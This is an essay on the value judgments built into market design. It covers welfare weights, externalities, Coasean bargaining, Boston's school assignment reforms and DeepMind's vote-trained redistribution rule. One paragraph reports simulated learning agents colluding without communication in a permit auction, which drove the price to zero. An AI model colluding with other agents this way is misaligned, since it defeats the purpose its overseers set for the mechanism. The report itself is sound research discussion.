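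If the planner must set a single price, this market price is the best choice until $m$ reaches 3. Above that, a higher price is better, even though some willing sellers will find no buyer. With $m = 4$, the market price is 0.20 and four fifths of the items are sold. At 0.25, every seller wants to sell but only three quarters of the buyers will buy, so a lottery decides which sellers trade. Buyers lose about 0.04 in welfare and sellers gain about 0.055. If the planner can set separate prices for buyers and sellers, she can do even better by dividing the difference among all the sellers, including those who keep their items.

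| Value of money to sellers ($m$) | Market price | Best single price | Best separate prices (buyers pay / sellers receive) | Extra payment to every seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 / 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.25, with a lottery | 0.50 / 0.125 | 0.1875 |

The sellers in the bottom row will sell their items for anything from 0 to 0.25. They might be poor, or they might have ordinary means and little use for the items, but they would behave the same way in either case. A designer who thinks they are just less interested should leave the price at 0.20. Auction theorists usually treat a dollar as equally valuable to everyone, which, as Dworczak and colleagues point out, is a strong assumption about whose welfare counts for how much.

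The best design also depends on how much weight the designer gives to each seller's gains. Setting a price above the market level and rationing sales can help the poorest sellers, but it is justified only if money is worth more than twice as much to them as to the average seller. The threshold is two because the higher price also attracts sellers who would otherwise have kept their items, and choosing among all the sellers by lottery wastes half of the gain. Iran, which has the only legal market in kidneys, sets a minimum price partly out of concern for donors, who tend to come from poor households.

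Many economists would reply that governments should deal with inequality through income tax and leave markets alone. In *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design*, Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues (2025) give three conditions under which this is right. People's tastes must not affect how much an extra dollar is worth to them, must not affect how much weight the planner gives their welfare, and must be statistically unrelated to their ability to earn. If any of these conditions fails, intervening in a market can achieve something that income tax cannot. For example, spending on healthcare reflects both income and illness. Someone who is poor and ill buys little care relative to what she needs. Her tax return does not show this, but a subsidy for small amounts of care can reach her.

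Two of these conditions are factual, but the one about whose welfare counts is a value judgment. A designer who leaves markets alone on these grounds is therefore still making a value judgment.

### Values that are not preferences over outcomes

Some values are missing from participants' reports because they do not concern how much anyone likes an outcome. Li (2017), in *Ethics and Market Design*, distinguishes outcomes from consequences. In market design, an outcome is a partial description of what happens, such as who gets which objects at what prices, and participants have preferences over outcomes. A consequence is the full state of the world that a design leads to, including effects that nobody's preferences cover. The outcome of a spectrum auction is an allocation of radio licences among companies, but its consequences include what the public later pays for mobile phone service. The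 consequences of a carbon permit market include its effect on how warm the planet will be two millennia from now.

In these two cases the missing values belong to absent people, and a designer could in principle assign them a number. Li's other examples are harder to treat this way. Stanford's economics department has its graduate students choose offices in turn rather than bid for them, although its members know auctions well. An auction would have shown how strongly each student wanted a particular office. But it could also have damaged the norm that students share the space as equals, which is not part of a student's valuation of the offices.

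The Public Theater in New York puts on free Shakespeare performances in Central Park, and some people pay others to queue in their place. Both sides gain, but the philosopher Michael Sandel, whom Li cites, objects that the practice undermines the event's role as a civic celebration. Exploitation raises a similar problem. If a desperate person sells something at a very low price, she is better off in her own judgment, so a designer who looks only at preferences will find nothing wrong with the sale.

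Li also imagines a university that can predict its students' choice of courses well enough not to need to consult them. He thinks it should still let them choose, because it is valuable for students to be responsible for what they study. If the predictions are right, assigning courses and letting students choose them put the same students in the same courses and satisfy the same preferences, so no formula that takes only the outcome and the students' valuations as inputs can rank one procedure above the other. In Li's notation, a value judgment $v(d, c)$ has to depend on the design $d$ as well as on its consequence $c$.

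A designer may also want to disregard values that participants do report. Economists who study online platforms generally consider racial discrimination by users regrettable, but a rule that maximises total reported value would count a racist preference like any other.

People also have preferences about norms and procedures, so a designer could ask about those too. Li accepts that this can work for some values, though the designer then needs a theory of which rules lead to which norms. He uses an imaginary conversation to show where the approach fails. Two bidders want to keep their valuations private, and an adviser offers to build a mechanism that finds out how much they would pay for privacy. A second adviser asks what happens if they want privacy in that mechanism too. The second adviser suggests treating privacy as a constraint, and recommends a form of ascending auction that keeps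 the winner's valuation secret but causes some logistical trouble.

### Writing a value as a payoff or as a constraint

A designer who has noticed a missing value can write it into the payoffs, as with the penalty on plant A, or impose a constraint, as with the ban on money in the allocation of offices. To write it into the payoffs, she needs an exchange rate between that value and everything else. A constraint seems to require less. If she forbids any plant that harms outsiders, she gets plant B without needing to know whether plant A's harm is 4 or 40.

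But she still has to say what counts as harm. Almost any plant harms somebody slightly. If plant B did 0.1 units of harm, the ban would leave only the option of building nothing, at a loss of nearly 14. So she will probably want a threshold, another number that no participant can supply.

A constraint also makes the participants give up some value, which here is 1, the amount by which they prefer A. Had they valued A at 1,015 in total, they would have lost 1,001 to prevent 4 units of harm. Designers who would write the same constraint in the original case would disagree about this one. Some would lift the ban, which means they were always willing to accept harm to the residents for a large enough gain to the participants. Others would keep it because they think the residents have a right that no gain can outweigh.

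Ng and colleagues simulate a larger case with two oil refineries. With no charge for pollution, both refineries produce at full capacity and emit 302,664 tons of greenhouse gas a day. If they have to pay $190 a ton, an estimate of the harm, their emissions fall to about 28,700 tons. The researchers then replace the charge with a cap of 15,000 tons, and the refineries bid for permits in batches of 3,000. When each refinery bids what a batch is worth to it, the last batch sells for about $0.9 million, or $300 a ton.

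Ng and colleagues present the cap as a way to avoid the economic modelling behind the $190 figure, since bidders find the price themselves. But that price measures the refineries' profits. Nobody harmed by the emissions takes part in the auction, and a looser cap would have produced a lower price. An authority that chooses 15,000 tons acts as if preventing the last ton were worth at least $300, and it needs grounds for preferring that figure to $190.

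Constraints do have one clear advantage in this example. The researchers also had agents that learned by trial and error set the refineries' bids. When each agent pursued its own refinery's profit, the average permit price settled at about $100. When both pursued their joint profit, they learned to collude without communicating, and the price fell to zero. The cap limited emissions to 15,000 tons in both cases. A designer who cares mainly about the quantity of a harm can limit it with a constraint even if she cannot trust the bidding.

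### How law and custom fill gaps

People often leave things out of agreements without disaster, which seems to count against the premise that self-interest does not restore what an objective omits. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why. Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not specify what should happen in every circumstance. Practically all contracts are incomplete, because the parties cannot foresee everything, drafting takes time, and a court may be unable to verify some of what matters. For example, a contract to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday may not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop.

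Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find close parallels in the rewards that developers write for AI systems. Developers cannot think of every situation either, and current training methods cannot achieve some of what they want. Misspecified rewards are therefore routine and mostly unavoidable.

They then compare a robot with a human worker. Both receive a reward for every box they carry across a room, and neither reward covers the vase of water that later appears in the way. The robot knocks over the vase. The human walks round it because her contract also has implied terms. If she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or reputation, or feel ashamed. Courts and social norms supply these terms, and she and her employer both know this when they make the agreement.

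The same thing could happen with the power plants. If participant 1 expects a court to make her pay the residents 4 in damages should A go ahead, A is worth only 6 to her. Out of self-interest she reports 6, which accounts for the full harm to the residents that the designer left out. A's total falls to 11, and B wins.

It does so only because someone else has changed her payoff. The judge has to quantify the harm, just as the designer would have done, and somebody has to be able to bring a case, which future generations cannot. But a court can wait until the harm has occurred and see how large it is, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that people sometimes leave contracts incomplete for this reason. The mechanism's designer also doesn't have to specify the goals alone, because legislators, judges and neighbours have already done much of that work, over a long time and without any common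 plan.

It is uncertain how far this help extends to artificial agents. People can usually tell what their community would condemn, and they mind its disapproval. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust method of alignment will need AI systems that can predict such disapproval and count it against an action. They do not think designers could simply write the norms down. Breaking the vase might be right if the boxes hold medical equipment that injured people urgently need, but wrong if those people consider the vase sacred.

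### Taxes and bargaining

Economists have two standard remedies for externalities. One is a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm they do to others. The penalty of 4 on plant A works like such a tax, and both are difficult to apply because the authority must know the monetary value of the harm and be able to collect the money.

The designer must also consider who pays the tax. Pai and Strack (2022), in *Taxing Externalities Without Hurting the Poor*, consider a planner who cannot observe how much people value a harmful good or how much money is worth to them. A Pigouvian tax is then the only Pareto efficient rule, meaning no other rule leaves someone better off without making anyone worse off. Yet it is the best rule only for a planner who gives more weight to richer people. With other weights, the best rule may cap consumption of the good or forbid it. Craig, Lloyd and Moore (2025),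 in *Do Distributional Concerns Justify Lower Environmental Taxes?*, find that the best taxes move back towards the Pigouvian level once their model allows for different tastes among people with the same income. How far distributional concerns should change the tax is therefore unsettled, and depends on people's tastes as well as the planner's weights.

In *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, Andrei and Garlappi (2025) try to reduce what the regulator has to know. They propose payments that depend on how far each participant's action departs from the market average and on a total outcome that everyone can observe later. Participants who disagree about the harm can then act on their own information without revealing it. This could help a great deal with harms whose size is uncertain, but a regulator still has to choose which outcome the payments depend on.

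The other remedy is bargaining. Ronald Coase argued that if negotiation cost nothing and everyone's rights were clear, the people involved would reach an efficient deal. In the two-plant case, the participants together gain 1 from having A instead of B, and the residents lose 4. If the participants are free to pollute, the residents can offer them 2 to choose B, which leaves both groups better off. If the residents have a right to clean air, the participants would have to pay them at least 4 to gain 1 from A, so the participants choose B. They choose B in both cases, and the assignment of rights affects only whether the residents have to pay.

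That result depends on the residents having money. Suppose they are poor and can raise only 0.8. If the participants are free to pollute, the residents cannot afford to buy them off. If the residents hold the right, they may need money so badly that they sell it for 0.9. Plant A goes ahead in both cases because, as with bids, what people offer or accept depends on their wealth as well as their need.

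Bargaining among many people has also been too expensive, which is why the hundred households stay at home. AI may change this. *The Coasean Singularity?* predicts that AI agents will dramatically reduce the costs of searching, negotiating and transacting. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, starts from the view that these costs are already collapsing.

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier describes what could happen if everyone had an AI agent to negotiate for them. The agent of a family whose child has asthma could charge diesel trucks for using their street, and a truck's agent would compare the charge with the cost of another route. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could immediately form a coalition and name a collective price. Krier proposes a regular tax on whatever price people claim, to deter them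 from holding out for absurd sums. If these agents worked as he hopes, they would solve the problem of the hundred households, since nobody would have to give up an hour to take part.

Bargaining agents would not give future generations a voice, and a coalition of poor residents would still tend to name a lower price than a coalition of rich ones. Krier recognises that willingness to pay is the wrong standard for some decisions. He proposes that agents use it for commercial matters such as delivery routes, and that each person have an equal vote on community values such as the character of a neighbourhood. But a route through a residential street is a commercial matter to the haulage company and may be a question of community values to the residents. Before the agents can begin, somebody has to decide which procedure applies.

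## The value choices in Boston's school assignment rules

In July 2005, the Boston School Committee, which sets policy for the city's public schools, replaced its rule for assigning children to schools. Economists had advised it for nearly two years. The records of that change, and of another in 2013, show to what extent choosing a rule meant choosing an objective, and whether the people involved knew it.

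School places have no price, so the city could not use payments to get families to report their preferences truthfully. But because each family cares mainly about where its own child goes, several very different rules can encourage truthful reporting without payments, and the committee could choose among them.

### Parents who strategised and parents who did not

Boston families listed up to five schools in order of preference. If a school had more applicants than seats, the city ranked them by fixed *priorities*. Children already at the school or at one that fed into it came first, followed by those with a sibling there. For half of the seats, children from the area around the school, its *walk zone*, came next. A lottery broke ties.

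The old rule, known as *immediate acceptance* or the Boston mechanism, placed as many children as it could in their first-choice schools, then moved on to second choices, and then to third choices. Every offer was final, so a family that missed its first choice could find its second choice already full, even if its child had the highest priority there.

Some parents understood this well. A parents' group in the west of the city advised its members to follow a popular first choice with a less popular, "safe" second one. The district's own guide suggested that parents consider less popular schools.

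In *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006) looked for parents who had not understood the mechanism. They could not observe families' true preferences, so they looked for a choice that would be a mistake whatever a family wanted, which was listing an oversubscribed school second. A school is oversubscribed if more families list it first than it has seats, so it is always full before second choices count. Of 15,135 students in the 2001–02 data, 2,910 (19%) listed oversubscribed schools first and second. About 27% of those students (782) got no place at any school on their list, and 63 of the 782 would have got one if they had left out their second choice.

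Sixty-three is fewer than one applicant in 200, but it covers only one kind of mistake. Other figures suggest that knowledge of the system was unevenly spread. The Lyndon, a popular elementary school in the west of the city with 50 places, was the first choice of 151 families but the second choice of only 45. At the Timilty, a citywide middle school with 263 places, 618 families put it first and another 536 wasted their second choice on it. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues suggest that parents interested in citywide schools had no neighbourhood group to warn them.

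### Three children and three schools

The economists offered Boston two replacements that let families safely rank schools in their true order of preference. Under *deferred acceptance*, each child applies to her first choice, and each school provisionally accepts the highest-priority applicants it has room for and rejects the rest. Rejected children apply to their next choice, and a full school drops a child it had provisionally accepted if one with higher priority applies. Offers become final only when the rejections stop, so a family loses nothing by trying for a popular school first.

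Under *top trading cycles*, children can in effect swap priorities. Each child points to her favourite school, and each school points to the child with the highest priority there. When these choices form a closed loop, every child in it gets a seat at the school she points to. The procedure then repeats with the remaining children and seats.

A small example shows how the rules differ. Ana, Ben and Carla are applying to three schools with one seat each. Ana prefers Elm, then Oak, then Ash. Ben and Carla both prefer Oak, then Elm, then Ash. At Oak, Ana has the highest priority, then Carla, then Ben. At Elm, Ben has the highest priority, then Ana, then Carla. If all three families rank the schools honestly, the rules place the children as follows.

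| Rule | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate acceptance | Elm (1st choice) | Ash (3rd) | Oak (1st choice) |
| Deferred acceptance | Oak (2nd) | Elm (2nd) | Ash (3rd) |
| Top trading cycles | Elm (1st choice) | Oak (1st choice) | Ash (3rd) |

The result of immediate acceptance is Pareto *efficient* but not *stable*, because Ben would rather be at Elm and has a higher priority there than Ana, who got the seat. The rule is also not truthful, because Ben could have got into Elm by listing it first. Ana would then have ended up at Ash, unless she had listed Oak first. If both of them rank schools strategically, Ana gets Oak, Ben gets Elm and Carla gets Ash, as under deferred acceptance. Whether Ben or Carla ends up at Ash depends on how well the families understand the rule.

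Deferred acceptance is truthful and its result is stable, but it isn't efficient here, because Ana and Ben would both like to swap. Top trading cycles is also truthful and makes that swap, giving both children their first choice. Carla goes to Ash either way, but under top trading cycles Ben gets a seat at Oak, where she had higher priority, so the result isn't stable. No assignment of these children is both stable and efficient, so somebody has to decide which property matters more.

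### Why the committee chose deferred acceptance

After more than a year of meetings with parents, a community task force recommended top trading cycles. *The Boston Public School Match* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2005) reports that when the School Committee asked the economists how to think about the choice, they asked whether anyone would mind if two students, each preferring the school in the other's walk zone, traded priorities. They said someone might object because the swap could add to transport costs, because the neighbourhood might benefit when parents walk their children to school, or because a family might sue if its child lost out to one with a lower priority.

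At first nobody seemed to mind. As the discussion widened over the following months, opinion moved towards deferred acceptance. Superintendent Thomas Payzant recommended it, explaining that one could argue that some priorities, such as those for siblings, "should not be traded away". The committee was deciding whether a sibling's priority is a personal claim to a place or a device for rationing scarce seats, and in this case it could see that this was a value judgment.

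Payzant argued for replacing the old rule mainly because families could then list their true choices without risking their chance of a place. He added that a truthful rule "levels the playing field" for parents who strategise badly or not at all. The district also expected to give parents simpler advice and to learn which schools they really wanted.

When the economists ran the three rules on the lists that families had already submitted for elementary school, 77.9% of children got their stated first choice under immediate acceptance, the old rule, compared with 73.7% under deferred acceptance and 74.1% under top trading cycles. The old rule's figure overstated how many children got the school they most wanted, since many parents had listed a school first because they expected to get in. But an official who only wanted to report as many satisfied first choices as possible would have kept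 that rule.

### Hitzig's normative gap

In *The normative gap*, the philosopher and economist Zoë Hitzig (2019) uses Boston to argue that this kind of advice brings with it more than the city asked for. She starts from the analogy between economists and engineers that Alvin Roth, one of Boston's four advisers, set out in his 2002 paper *The Economist as Engineer*. An engineer takes a client's purpose as given and works out how to achieve it. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues similarly compare Boston to a patient with high blood pressure, who is in danger but has no obvious symptoms. A doctor can take the goal as given because doctor and patient agree about what health is.

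Before economists can design a school assignment rule, they have to translate the client's purpose into properties such as stability, efficiency and truthfulness. Hitzig argues that a design built from these properties contains an implicit theory of justice, equal opportunity for welfare. On this theory, people should have equal chances to satisfy their preferences, whatever those are, and inequalities that result from their own choices are not unjust. Payzant's level playing field fits the theory well. Under deferred acceptance, a family can no longer lose a place through poor tactics, and the rule treats the family's list of schools as the measure of what is good for them.

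Hitzig then draws on the distinction in political philosophy between ideal theory, which describes what justice requires when background conditions are fair, and non-ideal theory, which covers what to do when they are not. Boston's background conditions included a federal judge's 1974 order to bus children for racial balance, followed by a racial preference in school assignment that lasted until 1999. A rule that treats all lists alike does nothing about differences in where families live, which schools are nearby and what parents know about those schools. Hitzig also borrows the sociological idea of performativity, that economic theories can help create the world they describe. A city that runs the algorithm puts the theory of justice behind it into effect, whether or not anybody has argued for that theory.

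The *normative gap* is the difference between what policymakers want and what the mechanism is designed to achieve. Laverde explains that people expected school choice to promote desegregation and equal access to good schools by separating where children live from where they learn. Deferred acceptance, however, is designed to satisfy stated preferences, subject to priorities. Hitzig concludes that mechanism design can make it harder for the people affected by a policy to criticise it on moral grounds, and so can serve as a "technology of depoliticization".

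Some of the Boston record supports her. The public consultation that began in December 2003 considered six proposals for redrawing the zones within which families could choose schools. The committee adopted none of them and took up only the recommendation to change the algorithm. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues themselves count it as a benefit that transparency moves some questions from "the political arena to the technical arena".

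They add that it clarifies which questions still have to be settled politically, and this is their real disagreement with Hitzig. If a truthful rule removes only the quarrel over tactics, parents have more time and better information for arguing about zones and priorities. If officials can cite the new algorithm as the answer to complaints about fairness, those arguments lose force. In Boston the wider argument returned within a few years, and data from the truthful rule helped the critics. This is evidence against a lasting depoliticisation, but not against the gap itself. The gap is also narrower than it first looks, because Payzant himself adopted the goal of protecting unsophisticated parents.

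### Can a designer stay neutral?

Li defends a version of the engineer's role in which designers study what each design leads to and leave fundamental ethical questions to policymakers, the people affected and ethicists. He argues that economists have no special skill at resolving such questions, and that a city that rejects their moral theory may also distrust their findings. But he still wants designers to consider ethics. There are too many possible designs to examine, so designers need some standard to guide their search, and those who do not state one will fall back on a familiar one such as efficiency.

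Li proposes *informed neutrality*. Designers would learn which features matter to reasonable ethical theories, define them precisely and work out which designs have them. They could then report, for example, that a rule is efficient but not stable, and policymakers would decide how to weigh those facts. Li illustrates this with an auction in which bidder A must offer $110 to beat bidder B's $100. The handicap violates equal treatment, but it makes the two bidders' expected gains more equal. A neutral adviser explains both facts and asks the policymaker which kind of fairness matters.

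Such advice can settle some disputes without taking sides. A policymaker who thinks an assignment must be both efficient and stable will learn that this is sometimes impossible, as it is for Ana, Ben and Carla, and so cannot always be a duty. Boston got such advice again in 2013, when *Simulating Alternative School Choice Options in Boston* scored rival plans separately on measures including equitable access to academic quality, closeness to home, diversity and community.

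Neutral advice is therefore possible, and the economists' question about trading priorities came close to it, but no rule can be neutral. The committee has to run one algorithm, and under it Ana and Ben either swap or do not. The committee cannot use a list of properties to decide between those outcomes without ranking the properties. Li would accept this, since he assigns the ranking to somebody else.

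The shortlist is the harder problem for his view. Both of Boston's options were truthful, and both took the priorities, the zones and the location of good schools as given. The advisers could be neutral about the remaining options once they had made truthfulness a requirement. They had good arguments for that requirement, but it reflects a judgment that protecting families from tactical mistakes matters more than, say, reserving places for poor children under a rule that parents could manipulate. An adviser can reduce this problem by showing more kinds of options but can't remove it, because any shortlist excludes some options.

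Li's division of labour also relies on policymakers who are, in his words, "often answerable to the relevant stakeholders". Boston's School Committee is appointed, and how it should be governed is still in dispute. Miller (2026) reports in *Council approves home rule petition on school governance* that the City Council voted 11–1 in December 2026 to advance a petition to change the committee's governance.

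### The walk-zone seats

The committee publicly debated the trading of priorities. It also chose the order in which the software filled seats, without realizing it was making a choice.

When Boston dropped racial criteria in 1999, many residents wanted a return to neighbourhood schools, while others wanted to keep choice across wide zones. The committee compromised by giving walk-zone children priority for half of each school's seats and leaving the other half open to everyone. The 2005 reform kept this split. Yet the share of walk-zone children at popular schools stayed at around 50%, even though they should have filled the reserved half and also won some of the open seats.

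Dur, Kominers and colleagues (2018), in *Reserve Design*, explain the puzzle with a school that has 100 seats and 200 applicants, half of them from the walk zone. Suppose the 100 best lottery numbers are split equally between the two groups. Boston's software filled the reserved seats first, so the 50 walk-zone children with the best numbers would take them. The remaining walk-zone children would all have numbers outside the best 100, so the open seats would go to 50 children from elsewhere. The school would admit 50 children from each group, the same as with no reserve.

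If the software fills the open seats first, they go to the 50 children with the best lottery numbers, 25 from each group. The reserved seats then go to 50 more walk-zone children, bringing the walk-zone total to 75. The size of the reserve and the lottery numbers are the same in both cases.

The real data show the same effect. Dur and colleagues reran the assignment for 8,333 applicants to the first year of kindergarten between 2009 and 2012. An earlier version of the paper, *The Demise of Walk Zones in Boston* (2013), adds an order that fills half the reserved seats, then all the open seats, then the remaining reserved seats.

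| Rule | Applicants placed in a walk-zone school |
|---|---|
| No walk-zone priority | 46.2% |
| Boston's actual rule, half the seats reserved | 47.2% |
| Half reserved, with the open seats filled in the middle | 50.7% |
| Half reserved, with the open seats filled first | 54.8% |
| Walk-zone priority for every seat | 57.4% |

Boston's rule had about the same effect as a reserve of 5 to 10% with the open seats filled first. Filling the open seats first while keeping the 50% reserve would have placed 640 more of these children in walk-zone schools. It would have barely changed how many children got their first, second or third choice, so a district that monitored only those figures would have missed the problem.

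The committee's 1999 policy made half the seats "subject to walk zone preference" but did not specify an order. A city that wanted only to guarantee neighbourhood children about half the places could have chosen Boston's order on purpose. But officials and parents believed that the reserve gave walk-zone children an extra advantage, and Dur and colleagues think the city clearly did not mean to undermine that advantage. The economists had missed the effect too. A footnote in the 2006 paper mentions that the software treated each school as two halves and assumed that students preferred the half with walk-zone priority. Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez, who co-wrote that paper and later helped to solve the puzzle, say the size of the effect was a surprise.

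Pathak and Sönmez found the error during a political fight. In January 2012 Mayor Thomas Menino called for a system that would send children to schools closer to home, and more than 70 public meetings followed. Half the seats already favoured neighbourhood children, so hardly anyone could explain how his complaint could be right. Pathak and Sönmez could answer by rerunning the assignment under other rules. They could trust the results because families had no reason to misreport their preferences under deferred acceptance. Truthful reports had not revealed the error, but they made it much easier to measure once somebody looked for it.

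When the mayor's advisory committee heard the findings in January 2013, the district's staff recommended filling the open seats in the middle. Supporters of neighbourhood schools wanted to go further, since they now had evidence that the 1999 compromise had never worked as promised. Some supporters of choice fought to keep the 50-50 split and the existing order for filling seats. Dur and colleagues remark that the split suited them because it looked like a concession but they gave up almost nothing. Other supporters of choice wanted to abolish the priority. The advisory committee preferred to keep the order and revisit it in two years.

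Superintendent Carol Johnson overruled it. She argued that the priority did not help children attend schools closer to home, although people had thought it did, and that the new system had to be honest from the start. In March 2013 the city abolished walk-zone priority for elementary and middle schools and adopted a plan that gives each family a shorter list of schools based on its home address. Geography therefore still affects assignment, because a child cannot get into a school that is not on her list.

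Dur and colleagues conclude that a reserve policy is incomplete unless it also specifies the order in which seats are filled. *Markets, market algorithms, and algorithmic bias* (2022) argues more generally that transparency should become a goal of market design. But Boston had published its 50-50 rule, and people still misunderstood it for more than a decade. A designer who wants the public to understand a rule has to publish both how it works and how it affects different groups of children.

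### Who gained

Boston was convinced in 2005 by the argument that a truthful rule would help less sophisticated families. England's nationwide ban on immediate acceptance from 2008 provided a large test of that argument. The government imposed the ban partly because parents who misunderstood immediate acceptance lost out. *From Immediate Acceptance to Deferred Acceptance* (Terrier, Pathak and Ren, 2026) compares 16 local authorities that had to switch with 49 that had used deferred acceptance all along.

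Poorer pupils did worse after the switch. Before the ban, their schools already contributed less to pupils' exam success than richer pupils' schools did, by 10.4 percentage points. A 2025 draft of the paper estimates that the switch widened this gap by about 0.8 points. Where competition for places was strong, the gap widened by 1.3 points, and poorer pupils' access to academically selective schools fell by 2.5 points relative to that of richer pupils. The likely reason is that well-informed parents had been avoiding the most popular schools for fear of wasting their first choice. Once they could safely list the schools they really wanted, they applied to the popular ones and crowded out poorer children who had been applying all along.

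The gap in exam results between richer and poorer pupils did not grow, and studies of other cities disagree about who loses more from such a switch. Terrier and colleagues cite work on Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Beijing in which better-off or more strategic families lose more, and work on Barcelona in which less strategic families do. The English result also depends on what is measured. A family may care more about distance or friends than about a school's exam record, so the switch could satisfy preferences more fairly and still make access to good schools less equal. Hitzig accuses designers of conflating these two goals.

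Boston's 2013 plan also disappointed many of its supporters. The Boston Area Research Initiative, a partnership of local universities, studied the plan's first three years in *An Evaluation of Equity in the Boston Public Schools' Home-Based Assignment Policy* (2018). According to Anderson (2018), writing for Harvard's school of education, the evaluation found that the plan had not significantly reduced inequities in access to good schools and had increased some of them. Children travelled slightly less far, but an account published by the Boston Teachers Union reports that segregation rose slightly and that only 5% of students in Mattapan, a mainly Black and Latino neighbourhood, had access to top-tier schools. Daniel O'Brien, a lead author of the evaluation, told Northeastern University's news service that a city cannot offer equal access to good schools unless every part of the city has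 them.

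## Asking participants to choose the objective

In Boston, officials and their advisers chose a rule on behalf of the families affected by it. If designers have no special right to make such choices, they could ask participants which rule they prefer and adopt the most popular one. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried this with a system called Democratic AI. They trained a neural network to divide money among people and rewarded it only for winning their votes (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*).

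### A rule trained to win votes

Four people play an investment game for ten rounds. In each round one player, the "head", receives 10 coins, and the other three receive equal amounts of between 2 and 10 coins each. Everyone privately decides how many coins to keep and how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a redistribution rule divides it among the players, who earn real money.

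The researchers compared their network's rule with three standard ones. The *strict egalitarian* rule splits the fund equally. The *libertarian* rule pays each player 1.6 times what she put in. The *liberal egalitarian* rule divides the fund in proportion to the fraction of her coins each player contributed. If the head contributes 5 of her 10 coins and the others each contribute all 4 of theirs, the fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2, and the rules divide it as follows.

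| Rule | Paid to the head | Paid to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Each rule has a weakness. Under the strict egalitarian rule, a player gets back only 0.4 of every coin she contributes, and in the experiments contributions fell from round to round. The libertarian rule does nothing about the unequal start. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the head in this example finishes the round with 8.9 coins, fewer than she began with. In the experiments, heads contributed less when the other players were poorer.

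Training the network on live games would have taken too much time and money, so the researchers collected games from about 4,000 pilot participants and trained other neural networks to imitate how they played. Each simulated player tended to vote for whichever rule had paid it more relative to its endowment, because relative payouts had best predicted how the pilot participants voted. The researchers then trained the designing network to win as many simulated votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament. They tested the resulting rule on new people, added those games to the data and repeated the process.

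The network's final rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, but it returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half their coins. To test it, the researchers had new groups play ten rounds under this rule and ten under a rival, in varying order, and then vote for the one they wanted to play again.

| Rival | Share of votes for the network's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
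| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on "rational" players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 63.3% |

The fourth rival was trained the same way, except that its simulated players tried to maximise their own earnings instead of imitating people. When endowments were unequal, the resulting rule favoured the three poorer players over the head player. The head player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, including the other three. The human referees were former players who had trained for up to an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won.

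The lead over the liberal egalitarian rule was small and uneven. The network's rule took 64.5% of votes when everyone had 10 coins, but only 47.4% across the two most unequal conditions, which is not reliably different from half. When the three poorer players had 2 coins each, a degree of inequality that Koster and colleagues compare to present-day Russia's, it took 162 of 372 votes, or 43.5%. (The paper's detailed vote counts also put the overall share slightly lower, at 53.8%.)

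### What the voters did not choose

Koster and colleagues argue that their method relieves researchers of "the burden of choosing a domain-specific objective". This is partly true, since nobody specified how much equality or productivity the network should aim for, and it arrived at a combination that beat the researchers' own candidates overall. But the researchers still gave it a more general objective, winning votes, and their decisions determined what a vote meant.

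The researchers recruited the voters online in Britain and the United States and gave each player one vote. They put two rules on each ballot and drew the standard rivals from a family of rules described by two numbers. A player who objected to starting with 2 coins when someone else had 10 could vote for a rule that compensated her, but not against the unequal start. The researchers had players vote after ten rounds under each rule and showed them an equal split before the referee's changes to it. They counted mild and strong preferences equally.

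Simulating the voters required a further decision about how they would judge a rule. They judged it by payouts relative to endowment, so an extra coin moved the vote of a player who started with 2 coins five times as much as that of a player who started with 10. When two rules pay about the same, maximising such votes is roughly the same as maximising a weighted sum of payouts, with each player's weight equal to one divided by her endowment. The designer of an affine maximiser has to choose weights like these, whereas Koster and colleagues estimated theirs from how people voted. That is an advantage of the method, but the estimate describes what wins votes. A designer who uses it to measure how much each person should count is making a further judgment.

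Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority at the expense of a minority. They consider the problem less acute in their game because the disadvantaged players outnumbered the advantaged one. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), on DeepMind's website, explains that the researchers set up the game this way themselves and that the trade-off between majorities and minorities needs more work.

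If three players had 10 coins and the fourth had 2, a rule that took the fourth player's share and divided it among the others could win by three votes to one. The others might refuse out of fairness, but the experiment gives limited reason to rely on that. In a survey after the vote, the best predictor of a player's choice was which referee she thought would make her better off.

The researchers say a designer could add protection for minorities to the training objective, much as countries write it into law, but they neither recommend nor reject this. Someone would then have to decide which groups to protect and how strongly. A majority vote is a poor way to decide that, because the majority would be voting on limits to its own power.

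### Other ways to take the goal from people

In Democratic AI, the researchers chose the rival that the network trained against. A follow-up, *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022), removed that decision by having the network compete against copies of itself. Groups of people played two games under the current version of the rule and voted for the one they preferred. The researchers used these votes to train simulated voters, without assuming that relative payouts determined the votes. After seven rounds, the new rule won 54.3% of real votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, a result just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

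The rule was similar to the one from Democratic AI, although the network had learned it from about a quarter as many games and without a chosen rival. This suggests that the earlier result did not depend much on the researchers' choice of rival. Both projects used the same game, the same kind of voter and one vote each, so the similarity doesn't show how much those mattered. Balaguer and colleagues warn that their method suits only situations in which people can safely live under unfinished rules while the network learns.

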